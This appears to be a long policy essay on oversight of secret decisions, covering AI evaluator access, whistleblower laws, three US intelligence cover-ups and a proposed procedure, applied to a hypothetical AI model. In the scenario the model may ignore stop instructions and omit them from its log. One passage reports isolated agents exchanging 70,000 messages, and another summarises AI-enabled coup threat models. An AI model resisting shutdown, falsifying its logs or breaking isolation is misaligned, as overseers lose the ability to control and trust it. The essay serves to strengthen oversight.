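Most outside evaluators see only what the company chooses to show them. OpenAI's framework says the company "may" seek input from independent testers. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how far third parties were involved in assessing a model, but the developer can comply by reporting that none were.

Evaluators often have to accept limits on publication to get access. When METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave it sensitive information on the condition that OpenAI's legal and communications staff approve its report. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account. A company with this kind of veto doesn't need to use it often, because the evaluator will probably want access to the next model too and so has a reason to avoid writing what the company would reject.

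METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 shows what an evaluator can do with internal records. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Nobody could have worked that out from Hugging Face's records alone. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had good reason to cooperate. A company has less reason to open its records for an incident that no outsider has heard of.

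In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies. An embedded evaluator might come across a problem that the company had not chosen to show anyone, which a visiting tester rarely does. The White House accord of the same month adds an external auditor and a board committee. Both are useful, but neither is a statute, so a company could still refuse an evaluator a file, end the arrangement or insist on approving what the evaluator publishes. Before relying on such an arrangement, a director should find out whether the evaluator can report to the board committee without an executive's permission.

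Illinois will be the first state to give auditors a legal right to see AI developers' internal materials. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they have published. A developer may require the auditor to read files on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. It can't make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

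The auditor checks whether the company has followed its safety framework and the law's publication rules, but does not have to test the model. The Act doesn't specify who decides whether a file is "reasonably necessary" if the company refuses to hand it over. The auditor can record the refusal in the report, but the company publishes that report with redactions, and state officials who ask for it may get a redacted copy too.

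### What employees may tell outsiders

Employees are most likely to know about an incident the company has decided not to report. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or has broken the Act. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

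SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. If an OpenAI engineer had emailed Services Australia about the breach in August, SB 53 would have offered little protection, because the breach was not catastrophic and a foreign agency isn't on the law's list of recipients.

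The most useful provision for a board is the requirement that large developers run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send the complaints and its responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not to any officer or director whom a complaint accuses. An engineer can therefore get an allegation about the chief executive to the board without the chief executive seeing it first. Quarterly reports are too slow for a safety emergency, so a sensible board would ask to receive urgent complaints the same day.

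Illinois's law also includes whistleblower protection and confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

A proposed federal law would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a House version. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a security weakness, a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, whether they tell a regulator, Congress or a superior. An employment contract could not waive these rights. The Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. The bill will lapse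 if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

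## Past decisions kept from overseers by one official or a small circle

No government has yet published a full account of a decision to hide something about an AI system from its overseers, so the next best evidence of how such decisions turn out comes from older intelligence programmes. In three American cases between 1985 and 2009, a President, a Vice President or one of their advisers did roughly what the deputy secretary did. Investigators documented the first two at length, but the evidence for the third comes mostly from press reports and one senator's account of a briefing.

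### Iran-Contra

A panel of judges appointed the prosecutor Lawrence Walsh as independent counsel to investigate the Iran-Contra affair. *Executive Summary, Final Report of the Independent Counsel for Iran/Contra Matters* (Walsh, 1993) describes two secret operations. In one, the Reagan administration sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. In the other, officials helped the Contras fight Nicaragua's government during a two-year ban on such help, which ended in October 1986. Officials diverted some of the arms-sale money to the Contras.

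President Reagan chose not to tell Congress about the arms sales to Iran. The law at the time required a presidential finding for a covert action, and *Iran-Contra Affair* describes three. The first was only oral, when Reagan approved the initial sales through Israeli intermediaries. The CIA's general counsel drew up the second to cover a second shipment that had already gone. Reagan signed the third, a written finding, in January 1986, but later claimed never to have read it. Under its terms, the CIA's director was not to report the finding to Congress until the President said so.

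The law at the time let a President report late, but the Justice Department did not write its very broad reading of "timely fashion" until December 1986, after the sales had become public. Reagan's reason deserves some weight, because publicity could have endangered the hostages. But he could have reported only to the Gang of Eight, and he did not.

John Poindexter, who became National Security Adviser in December 1985, separately decided to keep the diversion from Reagan. In July 1987 he told Congress that he had done so to protect the President from political damage if the secret came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Did Not Tell Reagan of Funds Diversion, Poindexter Testifies* (1987). He cited no statute that allowed this, and said he was confident Reagan would have approved.

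If Poindexter told the truth, Congress could not have learned of the diversion by questioning the President. Reagan's written answers to investigators, summarised in the Office of Independent Counsel's *Chapter 27*, fit this account. He said he had not authorised any profits from the sales and had no specific knowledge of the role of Oliver North, the member of Poindexter's staff who ran the operations. The deputy secretary has put her Secretary in the same position.

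Few lawyers were in a position to object. Poindexter and North worked for the National Security Council, which had its own general counsel, but the Office of Independent Counsel found that he was not involved in the operational details of either scheme.

Both operations became public within about a month. Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane in October 1986, and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales in early November. On 25 November Attorney General Edwin Meese disclosed the diversion, and Poindexter resigned.

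A year later, the congressional inquiry accused the administration of "secrecy, deception, and disdain for the law" (HISTORY.com Editors' *Congress issues final report on Iran-Contra scandal* (2009)). In 1993, Walsh concluded that senior officials had broken laws and executive orders, though neither Reagan nor his Vice President, George H. W. Bush, had committed a crime. But he found that both had contributed to "a concerted effort to deceive Congress and the public", a finding they called unfair (Los Angeles Times' *Probe Ties Reagan, Bush to Iran-Contra Cover-Up* (1994)).

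Walsh also came to believe that Reagan's senior advisers had tried to make scapegoats of Poindexter, North and Poindexter's predecessor, Robert McFarlane. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that one official acted alone, since superiors who knew more than they admit have an interest in blaming one subordinate.

Juries convicted North on three counts and Poindexter on five, but appeals judges threw out all eight. Congress had given both men limited immunity to make them testify, and the judges held that this testimony had tainted the trials, according to the National Archives. Walsh's office charged ten more people after those trials and convicted seven. One case ended because the government refused to release secrets, and Bush, by then President, pardoned two defendants before trial.

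Congress rewrote the law on covert action in 1991. Its rules on written and retroactive findings would exclude Reagan's first two, and two other changes also correspond to something that had gone wrong:

- The requirement for a finding applies to every part of the government, including the National Security Council's staff.
- A finding must state whether outsiders who do not answer to the US government will pay for the action or take a significant part in it, as private suppliers and foreign intermediaries had.

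An adviser who repeated Poindexter's decision today would break the law by running a covert action without a finding. But Congress did much less to prevent another decision like Reagan's, because it kept the phrase "timely fashion".

### The President's Surveillance Program

On 4 October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's interception service, to collect certain communications into and out of the United States without a court order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally required such an order. He also approved other activities, including the bulk collection of data about who contacted whom. In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of the agencies involved to investigate. Their public account is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program*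 (2009).

Bush personally decided whether anyone without an operational role could have access to the programme, according to Alberto Gonzales, then White House Counsel. David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's counsel, drafted the first authorisation and seems to have controlled much of the access afterwards. Until May 2003, only three people in the Justice Department, apart from the FBI, knew about the programme: Attorney General John Ashcroft; the department's intelligence counsel, James Baker; and John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. The White House never gave access to Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, who learned of Yoo's work from the press. Ashcroft requested access for his deputy and chief of staff but did not get it.

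Nobody in this group checked the whole legal case, and each official relied on a review he assumed someone else had done. Ashcroft certified the first authorisation on the day he heard of the programme, four weeks before Yoo wrote his first opinion on it. General Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the programme was lawful. Hayden's lawyers agreed orally but wrote no formal opinion, partly because Ashcroft had already certified it. Neither the NSA's general counsel nor its inspector general could read Yoo's opinion, according to the agency's own review in the *2009 Joint IG Report on the PSP Annex Vol. II* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009).

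The NSA's inspector general first heard of the programme on 13 August 2002, more than ten months after it began. More than 500 people had clearance by that June, according to a draft of the NSA review quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, so a wish to limit numbers hardly explains the delay. In *Reflections on the IG's Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco*, Brenner recalls that Hayden briefed him four months after he became inspector general. In the leaked draft, *NSA IG Report*, the NSA Office of the Inspector General could not determine the reason. The agency's general counsel said the President would not allow it sooner. Hayden thought it would have been inappropriate to bring in an inspector general before operations had stabilised.

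Brenner soon found that some NSA staff had unknowingly broken the terms of the authorisation, because Addington had refused to let them read those terms. The agency had also failed to report violations to its overseers, because none of them had clearance to see the report. By March 2003 Hayden was giving key staff written instructions and reporting violations to the White House. The inspector general's office never found intentional misuse of the programme.

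Overseers outside the executive branch learned less. The White House let officials brief only the presiding judge of the FISA court. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who took over that post in May 2002, could read a short legal memo but not keep it. The first congressional briefing, on 25 October 2001, was for the four leaders of the intelligence committees. Most members of those committees were not briefed until 2006. They had a good claim to an earlier briefing, because the Gang of Eight procedure is only for covert action and this program collected intelligence. The administration's best counterargument relied on the "due regard" clause.

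New lawyers found serious flaws in the legal case when they saw it. Patrick Philbin took over Yoo's role in 2003 and persuaded Addington to give access to Jack Goldsmith, who had replaced Bybee. Yoo had argued that Congress never clearly meant FISA to limit the President's power over national security. But he had not mentioned a section of FISA that allows interception without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section suggests that Congress had considered wartime and wanted warrants after the 15 days. Yoo had also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the leading case on the limits of presidential power in wartime.

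Yoo's worst mistake was misdescribing some of the NSA's activities, so his opinions did not cover those activities. Ashcroft wrote in May 2004 that he had been certifying the programme under a misimpression of them.

In March 2004 Ashcroft fell seriously ill, and his new deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the next renewal. On 10 March Cheney and other officials told the Gang of Eight about the dispute, but invited nobody from the Justice Department to explain its side. Gonzales recorded that the members agreed the programme should continue, but three of them, Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, later disputed this. Hayden gave the members' apparent support as one of his reasons for carrying on without the Attorney General's signature.

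That evening Gonzales and the White House chief of staff took the renewal to Ashcroft in hospital, but he did not sign it. Gonzales certified it himself the next day. The small circle Bush had created left even him poorly informed. When Comey spoke to him on 12 March, he seemed not to know the full extent of the objections, although his staff had known of them for weeks. Comey and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, were ready to resign. Bush changed the programme five days later.

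The defect was fairly easy to repair. According to the leaked NSA draft, the Office of Legal Counsel could support three of the four types of collection, but not the bulk collection of internet data. The NSA stopped that collection on 26 March, and on 14 July the surveillance court approved an order giving the agency essentially the same authority. The White House could have asked the court much earlier. Court approval did not settle every legal question, since in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the later bulk collection of telephone records, which the surveillance court had also approved, was unlawful.

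Bush also had to renew the programme about every 45 days, after reading a new assessment of the terrorist threat, but this requirement did little good. The CIA analysts who first wrote the assessments did not know their purpose, and the director's chief of staff added a paragraph, originally supplied by the White House, that recommended continuing the programme. Later analysts called the documents "scary memos" and understood that describing a threat would probably lead to renewal. A time limit is a weak check if the reviewers are not asked whether the programme is lawful or useful.

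Hayden thought the programme extremely valuable, and said it would almost certainly have located two of the September 11 hijackers had it existed before the attacks. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Its modest results were partly due to secrecy, because the CIA had briefed too many senior managers on the programme and too few of the working analysts who could have used the material.

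*The New York Times* revealed the interceptions in December 2005, after holding the story at the government's request. Nobody seems to have been punished for restricting access. Bush made Gonzales Attorney General and later put Hayden in charge of the CIA. The inspectors general called the reliance on Yoo alone "extraordinary and inappropriate", but Yoo, Addington and Ashcroft all declined or ignored their interview requests. In 2015 Brenner told an NSA audience that the programme had violated FISA, and that Cheney's office had made any internal debate about telling Congress "academic", according to The Intercept (2015).

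### The CIA programme disclosed in 2009

On 23 June 2009 Leon Panetta, four months into his job as director of the CIA, learned from subordinates about a counterterrorism programme that Congress had never heard of. He ended it that day and briefed both intelligence committees the next day. *The Wall Street Journal*, citing former intelligence officials, described it as a plan to kill or capture al-Qaida operatives under a 2001 presidential finding. WBUR (2009) reports that the agency had spent money on planning and perhaps some training, but that the plan never became fully operational.

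The evidence that Cheney ordered the secrecy is second-hand. The first reports relied on two unidentified sources, according to Stabroek News' *Cheney told CIA to withhold information* (2009). Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, then spoke on the record. She said Panetta had told the committee that others had told him of the Vice President's order, according to Democracy Now!'s *CIA Had Secret Assassination Plan*. The Jerusalem Post's *Cheney told CIA not to discuss secret counter-terror program* gives a milder version, in which Cheney told the agency not to discuss the programme with Congress "yet".

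If he did say "yet", nobody set a date for disclosure. The CIA's later directors had a different reason for keeping the secret. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Officials say Cheney told CIA not to discuss program*, they thought the effort was too undeveloped to warrant a briefing. The deputy secretary makes a similar argument when she calls her test result preliminary.

The argument has some merit, because agencies study many ideas that come to nothing and committees cannot usefully hear about all of them. But agencies must keep the committees informed of significant activities they expect to begin, so the duty can apply before a programme is operational. A plan to kill people is significant in any ordinary sense. A better defence would be that the agency never seriously expected to carry the plan out, though that is hard to reconcile with keeping it alive for almost eight years.

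Feinstein suggested that the administration had broken the law. Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House committee, told an interviewer that on at least one occasion "we were deliberately lied to" (MPR News' *Who's in charge?*, 2009). Panetta ordered an internal inquiry into the programme's history and how a series of senior officials had decided to withhold it (Los Angeles Times' *Cheney linked to secrecy of CIA program*), and the House committee opened its own investigation. Neither inquiry seems to have led to a public finding on who gave the instruction, or to any penalty for following it.

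The deputy secretary could fairly cite one part of this case in her own defence, as evidence that committees sometimes leak. Within about two weeks of Panetta's briefing, the public learned from a leaked letter by Democrats on the House committee that the programme had existed (Los Angeles Times' *What did the CIA lie to Congress about, and where was Cheney?* (2009)). But the letter was about the concealment, and the *Journal* attributed its description of the plan itself to former intelligence officials.

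### Error, protection and punishment

The surveillance case is good evidence that narrow access can hide legal mistakes. Philbin and Goldsmith found the flaws in Yoo's work within months of seeing it, and Bybee might have found them in 2001 if he had seen it. More lawyers might not have been enough, since the NSA's lawyers thought the programme lawful, but they could not read Yoo's opinion and so could not correct its account of the facts. Iran-Contra is weaker evidence because the officials who helped the Contras knew that Congress had restricted aid, and they might have deceived another lawyer too. Too little is public about the CIA programme to say whether lawyers missed anything.

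Hiding these programmes from the people they targeted clearly made sense, but it is much harder to find any benefit in hiding them from overseers. In the Iranian case, captors in Lebanon released three American hostages and kidnappers seized three more, so even the operation's gains were doubtful. Poindexter's stated aim was to protect Reagan politically. The surveillance programme leaked despite the restrictions. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer whom the White House had not briefed on it, later said he had tipped off *The New York Times*. He might have had less reason to call a reporter if an inspector general or a full committee had already been examining the programme.

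None of the known penalties was for the decision to withhold information. Poindexter lost his job when the diversion became public. He was convicted of conspiracy, obstructing Congress and making false statements, but the convictions were later overturned. The laws on notifying the intelligence committees carry no criminal penalty of their own. An official who tells a committee nothing therefore runs less legal risk than one who lies in response to its questions, so a cautious official has a reason to prevent the committee from asking.

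In the two later cases, newcomers (Brenner, Philbin, Goldsmith and Panetta) exposed or corrected much of what went wrong. Relying on newcomers would be unwise, because existing insiders had to let each of them in. Still, an official who inherits a decision to withhold information should ask for the original reason and check whether it still holds, as Panetta did and his predecessors apparently did not.

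These three cases are evidence of how secrecy of this kind can fail, but they cannot show how often it does. We can study them because someone exposed them, which is more likely to happen when an insider is angry or something has failed. Decisions that stayed secret are missing, as are those that ended quietly and well. Officials hid the Manhattan Project from almost all of Congress, and the project still has many admirers.

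| | Iran arms sales | Diversion to the Contras | Surveillance programme | CIA programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided to withhold | President Reagan | John Poindexter | President Bush, with Addington controlling much of the access | Reportedly Vice President Cheney, then successive CIA directors |
| Claimed authority | Power to delay notice to Congress | None in law; he expected Reagan to approve | The President's powers as Commander in Chief | The programme was not developed enough to report |
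| Who was not told | Congress | The President and Congress | Most Justice Department lawyers, most members of the intelligence committees and, at first, the NSA's inspector general | Congress |
| For how long | About 15 months | Most of 1986 | Ten months for the inspector general, over four years for most committee members | Almost eight years |
| How it came out | A Lebanese magazine | Meese's inquiry | *The New York Times* | A new director told the committees |
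| What happened to the decider | No charge; Walsh criticised him | Resigned; convicted on five counts, all later overturned | No known penalty | No known penalty |

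## Rules for a decision made alone

The surveillance programme went wrong despite having lawyers, signatures and regular renewals, partly because the people who signed had not seen what they were approving. A procedure for decisions made alone therefore needs more than signatures, including a standard for when secrecy is legitimate. Political theorists disagree about what that standard is.

### What makes secrecy legitimate

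Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that voters have to know what officials do to hold them to account, but that some policies voters want would fail if everyone knew about them. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* finds two justifications for secrecy in his work: that it is necessary, or that it meets a test he called second-order publicity, which allows officials to keep particular facts secret as long as the rules about secrecy are public. Necessity is the weaker justification. A post on the Blog of the APA (2026) grants that governments sometimes need secrets, but points out that citizens who don't know what officials are doing can't hold them to account or take part in the decision.

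Under Thompson's test, the White House could keep its benchmarks for AI models secret but should have published the procedure for using them. *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) proposes acting on a similar idea through a statute that limits secret law and a rule that courts reject such law unless Congress has clearly allowed it.

Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), doubts that making rules public would restrain anyone. Giving reasons for a secret can itself reveal something, so someone, usually the executive, has to judge how much explanation is safe. Officials can then offer reasons too general for anyone to test. Sagar's example is the American intelligence budget, for which officials had refused to publish even the total for most of the previous half-century, arguing that one figure would lead to questions about the rest.

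That example is out of date. In August 2007 Congress ordered the government to publish the total national intelligence budget, and in October the Director of National Intelligence reported that it was $43.5 billion. The government has published a total every year since but has kept most of the details secret. Sagar is probably right about rules that officials write and explain for themselves, but legislators can force disclosures that officials would not make voluntarily.

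In *Deep Secrecy*, David Pozen (2010) classifies secrets by how well they are hidden, not by what they are about. If an employee knows that her boss held a private meeting about her work, but not what anyone said, the discussion is a shallow secret, and she can ask about it. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, the secret is deep, and she can't ask. Pozen took this distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele and turned it into a scale for government secrets. A secret is deeper when fewer people know it, when those people are all of one kind, when outsiders know less about what is missing, and when outsiders find out later. The deputy secretary's secret is deep on all four counts.

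Pozen himself gives the best case for deep secrets. A plan to assassinate a foreign leader might fail if outsiders learned that any such plan existed. Health officials who find a new virus might cause a panic by mentioning it before they know how it spreads. He answers that both examples assume a small closed group will make good decisions without outside advice and is the right group to choose the goal. The health officials know a lot about viruses, but they have no special skill in deciding whether avoiding panic matters more than letting people take precautions.

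A more serious difficulty is that a shallow secret, whose existence is known but whose contents are not, can still do harm. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon has pointed to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal conduct. Protect Democracy knows from its index roughly what the White House is withholding, but it still can't read the records. An overseer needs at least to know that a secret exists, and also needs some way to get at the contents.

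Sagar thinks overseers will seldom manage that. They see what the executive lets them see, and judges defer to officials who claim to know the whole picture. When the press revealed the warrantless wiretapping, Senator Ron Wyden complained, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." Better access would not solve the problem, in Sagar's view, because the committee also works in secret. A majority from the President's party might protect him, a hostile one might misuse what it learns, and citizens could not tell if either had happened. Later inquiries have a similar weakness, since the executive decides when old files are safe to release.

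So Sagar ends up reluctantly relying on leaks. In his later book, *Secrets and Leaks*, he accepts that whistleblowing can be morally justified. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics* gives his threshold conditions: the disclosure must concern an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, and not threaten public safety disproportionately. He would still keep leaking illegal, because no single official can be sure which disclosures serve the public. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a critic of government secrecy, wanted "zero tolerance" for leaks, as Lawfare notes. In *Live and Let Leak*, the journalist Jack Shafer (2014) objects that Sagar exaggerates the damage leaks do and sets conditions too strict to be practical.

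Better conditions for leaking would not change the fact that a leaker, like the official who kept the secret, decides alone, and usually with less information. Leaking also requires an insider who knows the secret and objects to it, which in the invented case means someone on the deputy secretary's own staff. The best reply to Sagar is that overseers depend on the executive to different degrees. Canada's expert review agency can demand almost any document without a minister's consent. Citizens still can't check what such a body concludes in private, but if someone publishes the numbers, they can see whether officials sent it the notices the law requires.

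### The procedure

Pozen suggests that officials tell the public if they can, failing that another branch of government, then another agency, and only as a last resort other people in their own agency. An official who decides alone tells none of them. The procedure below brings in at least one of these groups, usually within three days.

1. Cite the authority. The decider names the statute, order or contract term that lets her withhold this information from these people. If they are overseers with a right to it, she must also name an exception to that right. If she can't, she stops here and shares the information.

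2. Write down the reasons at the time. The note says what harm disclosure would do and, just as importantly, what the excluded people may get wrong without the information. Deeks (2020) argues that reasons given in secret are useful even when outsiders rarely review them, because their audience includes the officials who carry out the decision and the administrations that inherit it. A note written months later is mostly a defence.

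3. Get a second signature from someone the decider cannot dismiss. To restrict a team, a superior will do. To restrict an overseer, the signature should come from outside the department, since the overseer is checking the superior as well. The signatory must see the facts and write down what he or she checked. This rule should prevent another same-day certification like Attorney General Ashcroft's.

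4. List who still knows, and what each of them knows. The deputy secretary's list would show that nobody outside her office knows about both the failed test and the nine weeks of use. She might notice the danger just from writing it.

5. Lodge a sealed copy outside the chain of command by the end of the next day. The Information Security Oversight Office could hold it. The keeper logs the date, the office and the expiry date, and opens the file only if that date passes without a renewal or a release. Pozen mentions a broader version, Sweden's official register of documents. Speed matters because, as Sagar recalls, officials destroyed documents during the Iran-Contra affair.

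6. Notify a named overseer within 72 hours of the decision. The notice says that someone is withholding information, from whom, broadly why and until when. It turns a deep secret into a shallow one. Information requests and lawsuits can't do this, Pozen points out, because people have to know what to ask for.

7. Set an expiry date. Thirty days is reasonable for a team, and seven for an overseer, the time the CIA's director has to explain an order stopping an inspector general. After that the excluded people get the information, unless the decider and the second signatory renew the restriction with fresh reasons. They must say whether it is still lawful and whether it is doing any good.

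8. Review the decision within 30 days of its expiry. The reviewer should be someone who did not sign it. A closed review doesn't have to wait until the files are safe to publish, so it avoids one of Sagar's objections to later inquiries.

9. Attach personal consequences. An official who skips the record or the notice faces discipline even if the secret was justified. One who files an honest record and turns out to be wrong does not. Without that second half, keeping a record would be riskier than hiding everything.

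American law already contains parts of most steps, scattered across different rules.

| Step | What US law already requires | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Written authority to classify; the document normally names the classifier | The same for unclassified information, and a named exception for overseers |
| Reasons | A short reason on a classified document; a fuller one when the President restricts a covert action finding | What the excluded people may get wrong |
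| Second signature | Only in some cases, such as an intelligence special access programme, which needs the Director of National Intelligence | One for every lone decision |
| Who knows | Approval by name for special access programmes; a record of which members received a restricted finding | What each person knows |
| Outside record | No general rule | All of it |
| Notice | Many separate duties, due at times from before the start to the following quarter | 72 hours for any lone decision |
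| Expiry | Ten years by default for classified documents; 180 days for a restricted finding | 30 days or seven |
| Review | Every year for special access programmes | A review of each decision by someone who did not sign it |
| Consequences | Reprimand to removal for breaking the classification rules | Discipline for a missing record or notice |

Many of these rules could begin without Congress. A President could order them for the whole executive branch, and a department head could adopt most of them internally. But a President who disliked the rules could revoke them unless they were set by statute.

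### Two proposals written for AI

Malik and colleagues would require a 72-hour notice when a government authorises an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. The rule would cover only systems that can start an operation without a human approving each engagement, and would exclude purely defensive tools. Officials would confirm to a legislative committee with access to secrets that they had established who deployed the system and who commanded it, and that someone had assessed proportionality. They would also describe the targets and foreseeable side effects. The executive would keep the underlying evidence, and the committee could later publish a redacted summary.

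Malik and colleagues would enforce this rule by letting the committee question the technical staff who did the review, in closed session, about what they examined and who approved it. A department can easily write a reassuring notice about a review that hardly took place, but several people will find it hard to keep a false story consistent through repeated questioning. Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight. They also cite research suggesting that legislators avoid laborious checks like this and prefer to wait for complaints. A dated notice might help, because it gives the committee one defined thing to look into.

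They concede a more basic weakness. In their first version, the duty to notify begins when the government itself determines that command responsibility is established, so an executive could avoid notice by never making that determination. They propose to tie the duty to the authorisation of the deployment instead. A minister could postpone the committee's review while the operation runs, but would have to give reasons, much as in Canada. This is a clear improvement, and the procedure above counts its 72 hours from the decision for the same reason. But a department could still try to avoid notice by having an operator click "approve" before each engagement and then arguing that the system isn't autonomous.

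The notice would not have helped with the deputy secretary's model, which reads messages and attacks nothing. It also does not cover test failures.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, considers how a head of state, a military official or a company executive might seize power using AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. One route is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the most capable models to themselves, perhaps citing security. With AI doing the work, they would need fewer staff, so fewer people could object or report them.

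Forethought wants developers to share information about what their models can do, how the models should behave and how the project is using its computing power, and to give several independent parties access to the models' capabilities. It also wants governments to build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, and to buy military AI from more than one supplier. It recommends security controls that hold even against senior executives. A model's overseers could then compare what an official tells them with what they can see for themselves, which would answer part of Sagar's complaint.

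Giving more parties access to a powerful model increases the risk of theft, since each one is another target for spies. Sharing information about capabilities carries less of this risk than sharing the models, and it would be enough for most withholding decisions.

Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to protect any such project against a coup from the start. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to taking power, but argues that one person cannot remove all of them and that a leader may never try without a clear opportunity. This argument is plausible for safeguards that other institutions control, and much less so for a policy that the leader can rewrite. The more recent White House accord of September 2026 provides for auditors and board committees, but these are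 for companies, so a project that the government ran itself would have neither.

### The deputy secretary's two decisions

Suppose the test fails on Monday 1 February 2027, and the deputy secretary makes both decisions at 3 p.m. Analysts have relied on the model since 30 November. Before starting any paperwork, she should warn the operational office that the model may ignore an instruction to stop and may leave that instruction out of the log, because none of her reasons could justify letting the analysts carry on unaware.

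| Step | Keeping the model's use from the engineers | Keeping the failed test from the committees |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Her power to classify, if she has it in writing, and the need-to-know rule | None that she can cite |
| Reasons, 1 February | An adversary could write messages to fool the model | The result is preliminary, and committees leak |
| Second signature, by 3 p.m. on 2 February | The Secretary | The general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, on details only |
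| Who will know both facts | Her office, the Secretary and the engineers who lead the testing | The same people and both intelligence committees |
| Record lodged, 2 February | With the Information Security Oversight Office | With the same office |
| Notice, by 3 p.m. on 4 February | To the department's inspector general | To both committees, from the Secretary |
| Expiry | 3 March | 8 February, for any detail held back |
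| Review | By the inspector general, by 2 April | By the committees, by 10 March |

The procedure reduces what is kept from the engineers. She has the power to restrict them and a sensible reason to use it. But when she writes down what they may get wrong, she has to admit that they will treat a fault in a model already in use as something to fix before release. The Secretary should ask a cleared tester about this before signing. The Secretary would probably agree to hide which office uses the model and whose messages it reads, but not the fact that it is in use. The lead engineers would know by Tuesday evening, and the restriction on the rest would last until 3 March unless she and the Secretary renewed it.

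The second decision fails at the first step. Analysts have depended on the model for nine weeks and nobody can trust its log, so this looks like a significant intelligence failure, which the head of the department must report to the intelligence committees. She never had the authority to withhold it, even with a second signature. The remaining steps apply only to details that the "due regard" clause may let her leave out of the first notice, such as the exact input that caused the fault or the name of a source.

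The Secretary could use a one-page notice to say when analysts began relying on the model, what happened in the test, that the result is preliminary, and what the department has done since. The 72 hours are part of the proposal, as the statute sets no number of hours for reporting a failure. If the deputy secretary still thinks Congress should hear nothing, she can ask the Secretary to take the question to the President. He might claim a constitutional power to refuse to inform Congress, but then the decision would be his, and several people would know he had made it.

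If no analyst had ever used the model, she would probably owe the committees no report and would need no exception.

The procedure covers only deliberate choices, and in this case perhaps nobody chose to keep the engineers ignorant in November. Someone in the operational office may have started using the prototype without thinking to tell them. A duty to report the first real use of a system could cover that kind of omission, which a rule about lone decisions can't.

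### Objections

Each step adds people who might leak the secret. For the engineers' restriction, these are a Secretary, an inspector general, a records officer and a few cleared testers, and telling them does not seem reckless. Telling two committees is riskier. Pozen accepts that a secret usually becomes less safe as more people learn of it, but he thinks the opposite may be true of the deepest secrets, because an unhappy insider with nobody to complain to may go to the press, as Thomas Tamm did over the surveillance programme. He also wrote that he knew of no evidence, even anecdotal, for the Bush administration's apparent belief that Congress leaks more than the executive does. If knowing that a secret exists would be enough to reveal it, the notice can go to only a chair and a ranking member.

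When a decision can't wait for a signature, an official should act first and complete the record within 24 hours. The restriction should lapse if nobody has signed by then. The covert action rules already allow something similar, with 48 hours for a written finding. Pozen lists conditions that make it less objectionable to keep outsiders temporarily ignorant of a policy: clear authority, a real crisis, narrow and uncontroversial aims, severe costs of disclosure, and full admission as soon as possible afterwards. The deputy secretary meets none of them convincingly, and the urgent need in her case is to warn people.

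A President may object that Congress cannot impose these rules on him. Pozen argued in 2010 that the Supreme Court had never recognised a power over national security or foreign affairs that Congress could not limit. Since then, the Court has held in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) that the President alone decides which foreign governments to recognise, and in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that Congress cannot limit several other presidential powers. Neither case concerned information owed to a committee, so the question remains open. The objection has little force for officials below the President. He can order them to follow the procedure, and an official who invokes his authority should be able to show that the President knows about it.

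Requiring a second signature works least well for a President, because he can dismiss almost anyone in the executive branch who might refuse to sign. A rule for him has to require notice to Congress instead. The record of his decision should also be kept somewhere he doesn't control, such as a committee's secure files.

Paperwork can become a ritual, as the surveillance programme's threat assessments did. Sagar predicts that officials will give general reasons if a form asks for them, so this form should ask questions that an official could get embarrassingly wrong, such as who knows both facts and what the engineers will assume. The reviewer should then interview the second signatory without the decider in the room, as Malik and colleagues propose for technical staff. Even a few interviews a year, chosen at random, would give signatories a reason to read the form before signing it.

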